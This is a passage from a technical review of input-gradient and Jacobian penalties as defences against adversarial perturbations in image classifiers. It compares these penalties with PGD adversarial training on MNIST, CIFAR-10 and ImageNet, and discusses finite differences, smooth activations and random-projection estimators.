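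That does not follow from the bound alone, because the penalty measures the loss change along one direction at each training image, whereas ω(h) is a worst case over every direction and input. Slope and curvature can also cancel, since a loss that bends downward along d makes the difference quotient smaller than the slope. The method penalizes the actual rise in loss at one nearby point, including any upward curvature on the way there.

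Their measurements give the idea some support. They trained six CIFAR-10 networks with the ℓ∞ penalty at λ = 1, changing only how they computed it:

| Method | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | 12.62% | 33.95% | 80.37% |
| h = 0.0001 | 39.68% | 50.95% | 84.20% |
| h = 0.001 | 25.84% | 38.81% | 78.65% |
| h = 0.01 | 14.47% | 26.54% | 69.91% |
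| h = 0.1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% |
| h = 1 | 5.51% | 45.93% | 83.86% |

Increasing the step from 0.0001 to 0.1 improved both clean and robust accuracy, but increasing it to 1 removed most of the robustness. The step size therefore needs tuning along with λ. One third-party implementation, *tulip.py*, uses a default step of 1.

The comparison with double backpropagation is harder to interpret. The finite difference should approach the exact gradient as h shrinks, but the network trained with the smallest step had more than three times the clean error of the one trained by double backpropagation. Rounding error is a possible cause, because a tiny step requires subtracting two nearly equal losses. In their work on weight gradients, Karakida and colleagues saw numerical instability at very small steps, and steps of around 0.1 gave better test accuracy than the exact gradient.

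The two implementations may also have penalized the gradient with different strength. In the ℓ2 runs at λ = 1, finite differences cut the average gradient norm from 3.05 to 0.35, while double backpropagation cut it only to 2.75. Finlay and Oberman measured these norms on the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, not on the loss whose gradient they had penalized, so the double backpropagation network may have lowered its penalty simply by becoming more confident. Their estimate of ω(0.5) fell from 1.80 to 0.02 with finite differences and to 1.31 with double backpropagation. Because the gradient norms differed so much, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop with finite differences came from the finite step.

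### Early tests on digits and letters

Ross and Doshi-Velez used exact double backpropagation with a squared ℓ2 penalty. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). For comparison, they trained an undefended network, a network with FGSM adversarial training at ε = 0.3, and a network with defensive distillation, which trains on the softened probabilities of an earlier network.

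They tested all four networks with FGSM and with a targeted version that moves the pixels towards a chosen wrong class. Against transferred examples, which are made on one network and tried on another, the penalized networks generally had the highest accuracy at large budgets. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the budget used in its training. The penalized networks did worse against white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the network under attack, and the adversarial examples made on them also fooled all the other networks. On SVHN, combining the penalty with FGSM training gave the best protection against white-box attacks and most transferred examples, but it did not withstand examples transferred from a gradient-penalized network.

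The good results on transferred examples are partly due to how Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ. They picked the value that gave the highest accuracy on transferred FGSM examples from a validation set, as long as clean accuracy stayed at 97% or more of its usual level. FGSM is also a weak test because it takes only one step.

A third attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), changes one or two pixels at a time until the network predicts a chosen class. It can alter an image so much that a person would agree with the new label, which makes accuracy a misleading measure. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore showed 11 people 30 images each. These were either JSMA examples from MNIST or SVHN examples made with a multi-step version of the targeted attack, and all had fooled the networks they were made for. Participants named the most plausible and second most plausible labels for each image,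 or marked it as unrecognizable.

On MNIST, participants chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made against the penalized network and 2.0% of those made against the undefended one. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. A looser measure counted a network's mistake as reasonable if a participant listed the target at all or found the image unrecognizable. By that measure, 41.8% of the penalized network's mistakes on MNIST and 81.5% on SVHN were reasonable, compared with 26.0% and 63.3% for the undefended network. The p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, so the study is suggestive at best. It also left out adversarially trained networks and used a variant of the penalty, based on the gradient of the cross-entropy between the predictions and a uniform distribution.

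### CIFAR-10 against PGD adversarial training

Finlay and Oberman made a more demanding comparison by training a much deeper network, a ResNeXt-34, and attacking 1,000 random test images with PGD and three other methods, one of which uses no gradients. They counted an image as misclassified at a given budget if any of the four attacks found an adversarial example within that budget.

| Training method | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
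|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| PGD-7, ε = 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| PGD-7, ε = 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |
| "Free" adversarial training, 8 repeats | 19.94% | 34.09% | 61.48% | 2.04 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 |
| Penalty, λ = 1, h = 0.1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |

The paper's text puts the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 percentage points at both budgets. However, its reported figures give 12.7 points at 8/255 when the comparison is with the network trained for that budget. The gap is close to 5 points (4.8) only for the network trained at 2/255. Sampling error on 1,000 images is around 1.6 points per figure, which is too small to explain the 12.7-point gap.

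The penalty looks better at the smaller budget. At 2/255, the penalized network came within 1.7 points of the network trained for that budget and took less than half the time to train. It also beat the network trained at 8/255, and its clean error was 7.3 points lower. A stronger penalty might have traded some clean accuracy for robustness, but the highest reported λ was 1.

However, increasing λ alone does not seem to have helped much. The journal version of the paper gives a step of 0.01 unless stated otherwise, which would include the run with λ = 0.1. At that step, raising λ to 1 reduced the error at 8/255 only from 70.41% to 69.91%, while clean error more than doubled. Most of the improvement to 58.69% therefore came with the larger step. Finlay and Oberman's 2019 preprint lists the same 58.69% result but gives a step of 0.01 for all runs, so anyone who follows its settings should expect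 a less robust network.

Free adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, so it took no longer than ordinary training. It took 40% of the time needed to train the penalized network, and its error at a perturbation size of 8/255 was within 3 points of that network's. However, its clean error was more than twice as high.

For ℓ2 attacks, Finlay and Oberman measured the average distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find. It was 0.81 for a network trained with an ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1 and 0.74 for one trained with PGD-7 at 8/255. They conclude that the penalty outperformed adversarial training, but the PGD network was trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalized network had higher clean error (20.31% against 16.33%).

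### ImageNet

Finite differences made it practical to train with an input-gradient penalty on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with the ℓ2 penalty on four consumer graphics cards. Training took 33.87 hours with λ = 1, compared with 20.30 hours for an undefended network. This is a 67% increase in training time, although they report it as 50%.

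An error here means that the correct class was missing from the network's five highest-scoring classes. On this lenient measure, the penalty at λ = 1 raised clean error from 6.94% to 10.26% and lowered error under ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 from 90.21% to 52.79%. At 8/255, it lowered error only from 98.94% to 95.93%. The average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example, the measure that matches the penalty, rose from 0.55 to 1.75.

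These figures come without results from an adversarially trained network for comparison. Finlay and Oberman left out standard multi-step adversarial training because it would have taken too long; earlier ImageNet runs by other groups had needed dozens or hundreds of graphics cards for more than a week. Finlay and Oberman also did not report a run with free adversarial training, which had added no training time on CIFAR-10.

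## How the activation function changes what a gradient penalty achieves

Finlay and Oberman ran their CIFAR-10 comparison on networks with ReLU, an activation function that returns its input u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, argue that this jump is a large part of why gradient penalties had lagged behind adversarial training. With a smooth activation function, an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on clean images came within five points of adversarial training on ImageNet.

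### Why kinks get in the way

Consider one neuron with output f(u), where u = wx + b and f is the activation function. The slope of the output with respect to the input x is w·f′(u), so a squared penalty on that slope is R = w²f′(u)². To adjust the bias b, training uses the derivative

∂R/∂b = 2w² f′(u) f″(u).

With ReLU, f″ is 0 on both sides of the kink, so the penalty's derivative with respect to b is 0. Let w = 2, b = −1.9 and x = 1, so that u = 0.1. The neuron is active, with a slope of 2 and a penalty of 4. Lowering b by slightly more than 0.1 would switch the neuron off and remove the penalty, but backpropagation returns a derivative of 0, so gradient descent on the penalty leaves b unchanged.

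Three common alternatives replace the jump in slope with a gradual rise:

- Softplus is ln(1 + e^u), and its slope is the sigmoid s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).
- SiLU is u·s(u).
- GELU is u·Φ(u), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u.

| Activation | Slope at x = 1 | Penalty at x = 1 | ∂R/∂b at x = 1 | Slope at x = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
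| Softplus | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| SiLU | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.19 | 0.98 |
| GELU | 1.16 | 1.34 | 3.66 | 0.97 |

At x = 0.94 the ReLU neuron is off and its penalty is 0, although the slope becomes 2 as soon as x passes 0.95. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can easily reach the steep part. Finlay and Oberman warn that the loss of a whole ReLU network can also rise quickly near a point where its gradient is small. With the smooth functions, the slope at 0.94 is already about 1, so a penalty at the clean input also acts on the steep part nearby.

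Etmann averaged the penalty over 256 points in a small ReLU network fitted to a sine curve, and the derivative of the average looked almost smooth as one weight varied. But averaging cannot restore a derivative that is missing at every point. For the ReLU neuron above, if x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, lowering b by 0.1 reduces the average penalty from 2.1 to 2.0, yet backpropagation returns a derivative of 0 with respect to b for every batch.

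The problem is less severe in a full network. A penalty on the gradient of the loss has a derivative with respect to each bias, because the bias affects the prediction error. The optimizer can also shrink the weights of active neurons. But the optimizer still gets no information about what would happen if a neuron switched on or off.

ReLU is the limit of the smooth softplus functions ln(1 + e^(αu))/α as α grows. The slope of each function rises from 0 to 1 over a range of width roughly 1/α, and its second derivative peaks at α/4. When α is large, this range is so narrow that hardly any training image falls inside it. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) describes replacing ReLU with softplus in a trained network to obtain second derivatives that would otherwise be zero.

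### A smooth network on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimized

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/c) ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and c = 0.225 is the standard deviation that scales the pixel values before they enter the network. Dividing by c puts the budget in the same units as the network's input. The penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the clean loss, so the objective is proportional to the first-order estimate of the adversarial loss at a budget of 6/255, not 4/255.

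They computed the penalty by double backpropagation and trained Swin-B, the base-size Swin Transformer image classifier, which has smooth activations. Starting from an ordinary pretrained network cut training from 300 epochs to 100, or from about three weeks to one on eight V100 graphics cards. For comparison, they trained the same starting network with PGD-3 at 4/255, using the recipe that had the best ℓ∞ result on ImageNet at the time. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

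| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD-3 adversarial training at 4/255, with slightly higher clean accuracy. It trailed by 4.5 points at 4/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 0.4 at 1/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that a network trained adversarially for the smaller budgets might do better, so the comparisons there may understate the gap. Above 4/255, they switched to PGD-100 to save computing time. The gap grew but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

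A larger penalty recovers some of the difference. Training for another 30 epochs with weights of 0.6 and 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

The penalty needs five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for PGD-3. Measured times per batch are nearly proportional to those counts, at 1.85 seconds for the penalty, 0.75 for ordinary training and 2.94 for PGD-3. The penalty takes 63% as long as PGD-3 and about two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

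Small gradients could have weakened the attacks without making the network robust, so the team ran several checks. Doubling the iterations of every AutoAttack component except Square Attack raised the success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. Examples made on the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct attacks, leaving 63.6% accuracy versus 54% under PGD-100. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew. If gradient masking were present, at least one of these tests would probably have turned out differently.

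### Why the gap widens with the budget

At clean images, the network trained with the gradient penalty and the one trained with PGD-3 have similar gradient norms and loss curvature. The input gradients of both have an average ℓ2 norm of 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the undefended network. The largest curvature of the loss averages 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with PGD-3, compared with around a million for the undefended network. The penalty contains no curvature term, so the lower curvature is a by-product of shrinking the gradient.

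The two networks differ away from the clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared them along the straight line from each image to its PGD-5 adversarial example. The adversarially trained network started with a slightly higher loss, but the penalized network's loss, gradient norm and curvature rose faster. Between random points within the perturbation budget, the penalized network's loss also departed from linearity by more than twice as much on average. They suggest that the penalized network overfits to the clean points, which would explain why it looks as smooth as the other network at those points but is less robust.

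*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different method, which linearizes the network to find perturbations without computing input gradients. On MNIST, the method matched PGD training with three steps for ℓ2 perturbations up to 2% of the image's norm, and PGD training with 40 steps for perturbations up to 1.2%. It fell behind at larger sizes.

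Applying the penalty to perturbed images instead of clean ones improves robust accuracy slightly. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty on adversarial inputs raised its robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Fine-tuning the penalized network for ten epochs on images with Gaussian noise raised its robust accuracy by about 0.4 points.

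### ReLU, GELU and SiLU in the same network

Swin-B differs from older networks in much more than its activation function, so its result alone cannot show that smoothness matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU with GELU or SiLU. This cut clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned for three epochs to restore it, and did the same for the ReLU version. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, either with PGD-3 or with the clean loss and the penalty weighted equally. They kept batch normalization in evaluation mode throughout to isolate the effect of the activation.

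| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| PGD-3 | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| PGD-3 | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| PGD-3 | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The ReLU network reached 31.6% with adversarial training, so it can be robust. Under the penalty it lost most of its clean accuracy as well, which suggests the optimizer failed to find a good solution.

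The optimizer also matters. An undefended Swin-B has an average ℓ1 gradient norm of 3,892 and an adversarially trained one has 37, so training with the penalty has to shrink the norm about a hundredfold. Even smooth networks collapsed at the required penalty strength when the team used a non-adaptive optimizer or too high a learning rate. They used AdamW, an adaptive optimizer that scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, with a starting learning rate of 0.00001, and raised the penalty weight gradually over the first five epochs. Their conference poster, *Characterising Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, lists smooth activations and adaptive optimizers as the key ingredients at large scale. An adaptive optimizer is not enough on its own, since the ReLU network failed with AdamW too.

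### Evidence from other networks

Gradient penalties can work on ReLU networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that small ReLU networks trained with penalties matched adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10, although the test attack was only about 1.3/255. The ResNet-50 ablation used a single, much stronger setting, and a weaker penalty might have given the ReLU network higher clean and adversarial accuracy.

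Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks also gained robustness at 8/255, but their penalty estimated the gradient with finite differences, and a finite step can carry the input across a kink. Suppose the rest of the network directs the step from x = 0.94 towards larger x. A step of 0.1 then raises the output of the ReLU neuron described above from 0 to 0.18, which gives an estimated slope of 1.8, although the exact derivative at x = 0.94 is 0. This may partly explain why the penalty worked on their ReLU networks.

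The clearest evidence that kinks harm training comes from adversarial training. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step attacks. They kept ReLU in the forward pass but used the slope of a sharp softplus (α = 10) in the backward pass, so only the gradients changed. Robust accuracy under PGD-200 at 4/255 rose from 33.0% to 34.5% when they smoothed only the attack's gradients, to 35.8% when they smoothed only the weight updates, and to 36.9% with both. Using softplus in the forward pass as well gave 38.7%, and SiLU gave 42.3%. Nobody seems to have run the backward-only test with a gradient penalty, where the effect should be larger if kinks are the cause.

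These results also cast doubt on a comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who report that a smooth activation helps the penalty more than 20 times as much as it helps adversarial training. They base this on GELU adding about 23 points with the penalty and one point with adversarial training. But Xie and colleagues gained 9.3 points under adversarial training by switching to SiLU. Xie's group used a one-step attack instead of a three-step one, but a second step improved their ReLU network by only 0.6 points, so the extra steps probably do not account for the whole difference.

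Xie and colleagues' SiLU network also had 69.7% clean accuracy, nine points more than the adversarially trained SiLU network in the ablation. The robust accuracies are harder to compare because AutoAttack is stricter than PGD-200, but the adversarial baseline in the ablation looks weak. Xie and colleagues estimate that single-step training takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, so it may be a better choice than the penalty for a ResNet-50. Single-step training was less reliable on Swin-B. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that it collapsed at epoch 43, just before which it trailed the penalty by 0.8 points under PGD-10. By epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but less than 10% under PGD-100.

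A similar problem affects their result on CIFAR-10. A small residual network trained with the penalty reached 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for PGD-3. Both PGD-3 figures are low for CIFAR-10, and the results table lists the training budget as 4, half the test budget, though this may be an error in the table. The paper does not name the activation function used in this experiment, so the result adds little to the case for smoothness.

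No one seems to have directly replicated the ImageNet result. All its tests use ℓ∞ budgets, and all the ImageNet networks start from pretrained weights, so it is unclear whether the penalty would work as well when training from scratch or against ℓ2 attacks. More recent work supports the idea that activation functions affect input curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) lists replacing ReLU with a smoother function among the ways to reduce curvature with little extra computation, and estimates that explicit penalties take about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

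An activation function can be too smooth, however. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature of the activation function under several kinds of adversarial training. Robustness peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Lower values limited what the network could represent, and higher values led to sharper minima that generalized worse.

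That range is well above the values for softplus (0.25), SiLU (0.5) and GELU (0.80), so the best activation in this family bends more abruptly than any of them. The largest second derivative cannot be the only factor, because Xie and colleagues got better results from SiLU than from the sharp softplus, whose value is 2.5. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports that LeakyReLU gives more stable gradients and better robustness, although it still has a kink, smaller than ReLU's. Neither finding concerns gradient penalties, which use second derivatives more directly and may favour a different amount of curvature.

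### Gradients that follow image edges

Robust networks differ from undefended ones in where the loss gradient is large, as well as in its overall size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the magnitude of the loss gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there, both on a log scale. The correlation was −0.44 for the undefended Swin-B, which was most sensitive in flat regions, and +0.57 for both robust versions, which were most sensitive along edges.

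They then trained a network to show this pattern, to test whether the pattern causes robustness or only accompanies it. The new loss term rewarded a high cosine similarity between the gradient of one class's logit and a map of the image's edges, but did not constrain the gradient's size. At each step they drew the class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned higher probability. After 128 epochs the network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of PGD-3's robust accuracy.

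They conclude that alignment with edges directly causes robustness. Training for alignment did improve robustness, but it also made the gradients smoother and may have made them smaller, so the experiment does not separate the effect of direction from that of size. The results also depended on which gradient was aligned. Training to align the loss gradient made no progress in 27 epochs. Training to align the absolute value of the class gradient converged, but the network met the objective with gradients that flipped sign from pixel to pixel, and it did not become robust.

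The gradients of adversarially trained networks contained more values close to zero than the penalized network's gradients, and almost all of the difference was in the green colour channel. Another attempt to copy adversarially trained networks, by doubling the penalty on that channel, lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.3. The difference in sparsity may not be general, because Lunk and colleagues found slightly sparser gradients with their gradient penalty than with adversarial training (0.22 against 0.20 on a scale where ordinary training scored 0.12).

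## Penalizing the Jacobian of the network's outputs

The input gradient of the loss depends both on how steeply the logits change and on how wrong the prediction is. A Jacobian penalty keeps only the first factor. It adds up the squares of all the entries of the Jacobian J:

‖J‖_F² = sum over classes c and inputs i of (∂z_c/∂x_i)².

The square root of this sum is the Frobenius norm. In the toy model with two inputs, where the rows of J are (2, −1) and (−1, 3), the penalty is 4 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 15.

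### What the loss gradient leaves out

The chain rule links the loss gradient to J, because the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the correct label:

∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − y).

Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, used this identity to show that double backpropagation penalizes a single weighted combination of the rows of J. If p_y is the probability of the correct class, the length of p − y is at most √2(1 − p_y), and therefore

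‖∇ℓ‖₂ ≤ √2 (1 − p_y) σ₁,

where σ₁ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a change in the input. A small Jacobian guarantees a small loss gradient, but the reverse does not hold. At p_y = 0.999, the gradient is at most 0.0014σ₁, however steep the logits are.

This makes the loss-gradient penalty hard to tune. Varga and colleagues trained on 2,000 MNIST digits and found that its best weight was 50, compared with 0.01 for a penalty on the logits' Jacobian. They had to choose the loss-gradient weight carefully so that the penalty didn't vanish too early or too late in training, whereas the Jacobian penalty worked well over a wide range of weights.

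A penalty on the Jacobian of the probabilities has the same weakness. That Jacobian equals (diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, and diag(p) − ppᵀ goes to zero as the network becomes certain. In the same MNIST experiments, test accuracy was 97.63% with this penalty and 97.79% with a penalty on the Jacobian of the logits, a small but statistically significant difference.

The logit version also needs no labels, since J covers every class, but it penalizes slopes that all the logits share. Adding (5, 5) to both rows of J in the toy model raises ‖J‖_F² from 15 to 145 but changes no prediction, because only differences between logits matter. Training can remove the shared part without reducing accuracy, and the cross-Lipschitz penalty ignores it by using differences between rows.

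In a ReLU network, a Jacobian penalty gives the biases no gradient, whereas a loss-gradient penalty still gives them one through the predicted probabilities p. Varga and colleagues noted the missing gradient but saw no optimization problems they could attribute to it.

### Frobenius norm and spectral norm

J stretches some input directions more than others. Its singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them, σ₁, is the spectral norm. An ℓ2 attacker who wants to move the logits as far as possible pushes along that direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. With C classes at most C of them are nonzero, so

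σ₁ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √C σ₁.

In the toy model, the spectral norm is 3.62 and the Frobenius norm is 3.87. The Frobenius norm can be up to 3.2 times the spectral norm with ten classes, and up to 32 times with 1,000 classes.

Strictly, the Frobenius norm measures the response to random noise. If each input coordinate receives independent noise of variance η², the expected squared change in the logits is about η²‖J‖_F². *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) makes the same connection. By the inequality above, a small Frobenius norm also guarantees a small spectral norm, which makes the penalty useful against attackers. But two penalties within a constant factor of each other can train very different networks, as Varga and colleagues point out using ℓ1 and ℓ2 weight decay.

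The Frobenius norm suits ℓ∞ attacks less well than ℓ2 attacks. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) shows that a loss with an ℓ2 Jacobian penalty is approximately an upper bound on the adversarial loss under ℓ2 attack, and that ℓ∞ attacks require an ℓ1 penalty instead. The sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries can exceed the Frobenius norm by a factor of up to the square root of the number of entries, or about 175 for a CIFAR-10 network. Researchers still use the Frobenius norm, mainly because estimating it takes little compute.

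Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) showed in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* that, to first order, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction is at least the margin between the top two logits divided by √2‖J‖_F. For the toy model, this bound is 0.183 and the true distance is 0.2. In a deep network, the formula is only an estimate because J changes between the input and the decision boundary.

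### Estimating the norm from one random projection

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class. A random projection replaces these with a single pass:

1. Draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class.
2. Compute the weighted sum of logits v·z, which is a single number.
3. Run the network backward from v·z to the pixels. The result is vJ, a random combination of the rows of J.
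4. Use C‖vJ‖² as the penalty.

The factor C makes the estimate correct on average. Written out, ‖vJ‖² is the sum over all pairs of classes of v_c v_d (JJᵀ)_cd. If v is uniform on the unit sphere, flipping the sign of one entry is equally likely, so v_c v_d averages to zero for different classes. The squares v_c² add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/C. Only the diagonal of JJᵀ survives, and its sum is ‖J‖_F². Hence

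‖J‖_F² = C · E‖vJ‖².

Suppose J has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so that ‖J‖_F² is 10. A random unit vector v = (cos θ, sin θ) gives the estimate 2‖Jᵀv‖² = 2(9cos²θ + sin²θ) = 10 + 8cos 2θ. The estimate is 18 when v points along the first logit and 2 when it points along the second. Over all angles, its mean is the correct value, 10, and its standard deviation is 5.7, more than half of that.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, derived the variance for any J and showed that it is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the squared mean. For ten classes, the standard deviation can therefore reach 122% of the true value. It is largest when the Jacobian has only one nonzero singular value, and zero when all C singular values are equal. Averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces the maximum to about 12% if the errors are independent and the images' Jacobians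 have similar norms. In their MNIST experiments with batches of that size, networks trained with one projection had nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as networks trained with the exact penalty.

Other random vectors also work. Varga and colleagues mostly used vectors with normally distributed entries, which need no factor C but would raise the standard deviation in the example to 12.8. They noticed no difference in practice between these and unit vectors. Vectors whose entries are each randomly +1 or −1 would give exactly 10 on every draw in the example because the two rows are perpendicular.

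The algorithm in the paper by Hoffman and colleagues is the better guide for implementing the method because it includes the factor C. Equation 8, which averages several projections, omits this factor, although the equation just before it includes it. Code based on equation 8 would apply a penalty ten times too weak on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet. The definitions of Varga and colleagues are similarly inconsistent because they divide by the number of classes an extra time in one place, so penalty weights from different papers are not directly comparable.

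### From one pass per class to one extra pass

Researchers first used Jacobian penalties in image classification to improve accuracy on new data. In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) defined the margin of a training image as the radius of the largest ball around it in which the prediction stays correct. They proved that if the spectral norm of the Jacobian is bounded near the training images, the gap between training and test error has a bound that does not grow with the network's depth or width. Their penalty measures the Jacobian only at the training images themselves, so it does not enforce the theorem's condition.

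They computed the exact norm, which requires an amount of computation proportional to the number of classes. To reduce the computation for larger problems, they penalized each layer separately, as Gu and Rigazio had done in 2014 for the same reason. Hoffman and colleagues argue that layer-wise penalties restrict the network more than necessary, because the full Jacobian is a product of layer Jacobians and can be small even when the individual factors are large.

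Varga and colleagues introduced the random projection, and their accuracy gains were largest with little training data. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the projected penalty raised test accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%, but with the full training set and data augmentation it never added more than 0.03 points.

They also considered the objection that a network could be flat at each training point and steep in between. They trained a small network on 100 noisy samples of a sine curve, and the penalty smoothed the whole curve, cutting the error by up to a factor of ten. The network could represent a staircase with a flat step at every sample, since it learned one when they duplicated each point a short distance away, but gradient descent did not find that solution without the duplicates. This is reassuring about typical points on a one-dimensional curve, but an attacker with 3,072 inputs looks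 for the least typical point nearby.

Hoffman and colleagues then analysed the estimator's error and applied it to robustness. Training with one projection took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small MNIST network and up to twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

### Early results against weak attacks

Jakubovitz and Giryes added the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. This gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than using the penalty from the start, and the method can also be applied to an existing network. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack that treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the prediction changes. The table gives the average size of the perturbation DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm.

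| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 22.38% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 23.43% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 29.03% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.24% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 36.29% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance on CIFAR-10 and left clean accuracy at 89.2%, compared with 88.8% for the undefended network. It also gave the highest accuracy under FGSM. Under JSMA, it performed best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the input-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the MNIST result to the mismatch between an ℓ2 penalty and an attack that limits the number of changed pixels.

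This is not strong evidence by present standards. FGSM takes one step, and DeepFool stops at the first boundary it crosses, so a more careful search could find smaller perturbations. The adversarial training baseline mixed perturbed images into the training data, an early recipe that barely changed the DeepFool distance on CIFAR-10. The experiments did not include a comparison with PGD training.

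Their measurements of J itself are more informative. On MNIST, the penalized network's J had an average Frobenius norm of 0.032 on clean images and 0.055 on their DeepFool versions, a rise of 75%. The norm rose by 34% in the undefended network and by only 1% in the adversarially trained one. The penalized network was the flattest of the three on both sets of images, but its advantage was smaller on the DeepFool images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later saw the same pattern with a loss-gradient penalty on ImageNet.

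Hoffman and colleagues used stronger attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner. PGD took steps of 1/255, with the total perturbation limited to 32/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimizer to look for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction. On MNIST, the penalty cut the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1 with no loss of clean accuracy, and the penalized network withstood both attacks better than an adversarially trained one.

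However, that baseline was very weak. It was trained on FGSM examples with budgets drawn at random between 0 and 0.01, so the PGD test allowed perturbations more than 12 times as large as any it had seen in training. By comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on digits with a budget of 0.25.

The CIFAR-10 results were less clear. In a small convolutional network, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 115 to 4.0 and clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. The penalty still helped against noise and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results under PGD once the attack was strong enough to fool the network on many images. On the ResNet-18, the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on some images at any distance. An attack with no distance limit should eventually succeed on every image, so the search must have got stuck. Hoffman and colleagues say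 they had not tuned it carefully.

They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which would have been impractical if each step had required 1,000 backward passes. The penalty improved robustness to both attacks, but they did only one run and did not compare the network with an adversarially trained one. The penalty had no visible effect on robustness to random noise, which is odd because noise is the one perturbation whose effect the Frobenius norm measures directly. They suspected that the undefended network was already robust to noise.

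### A comparison with PGD training

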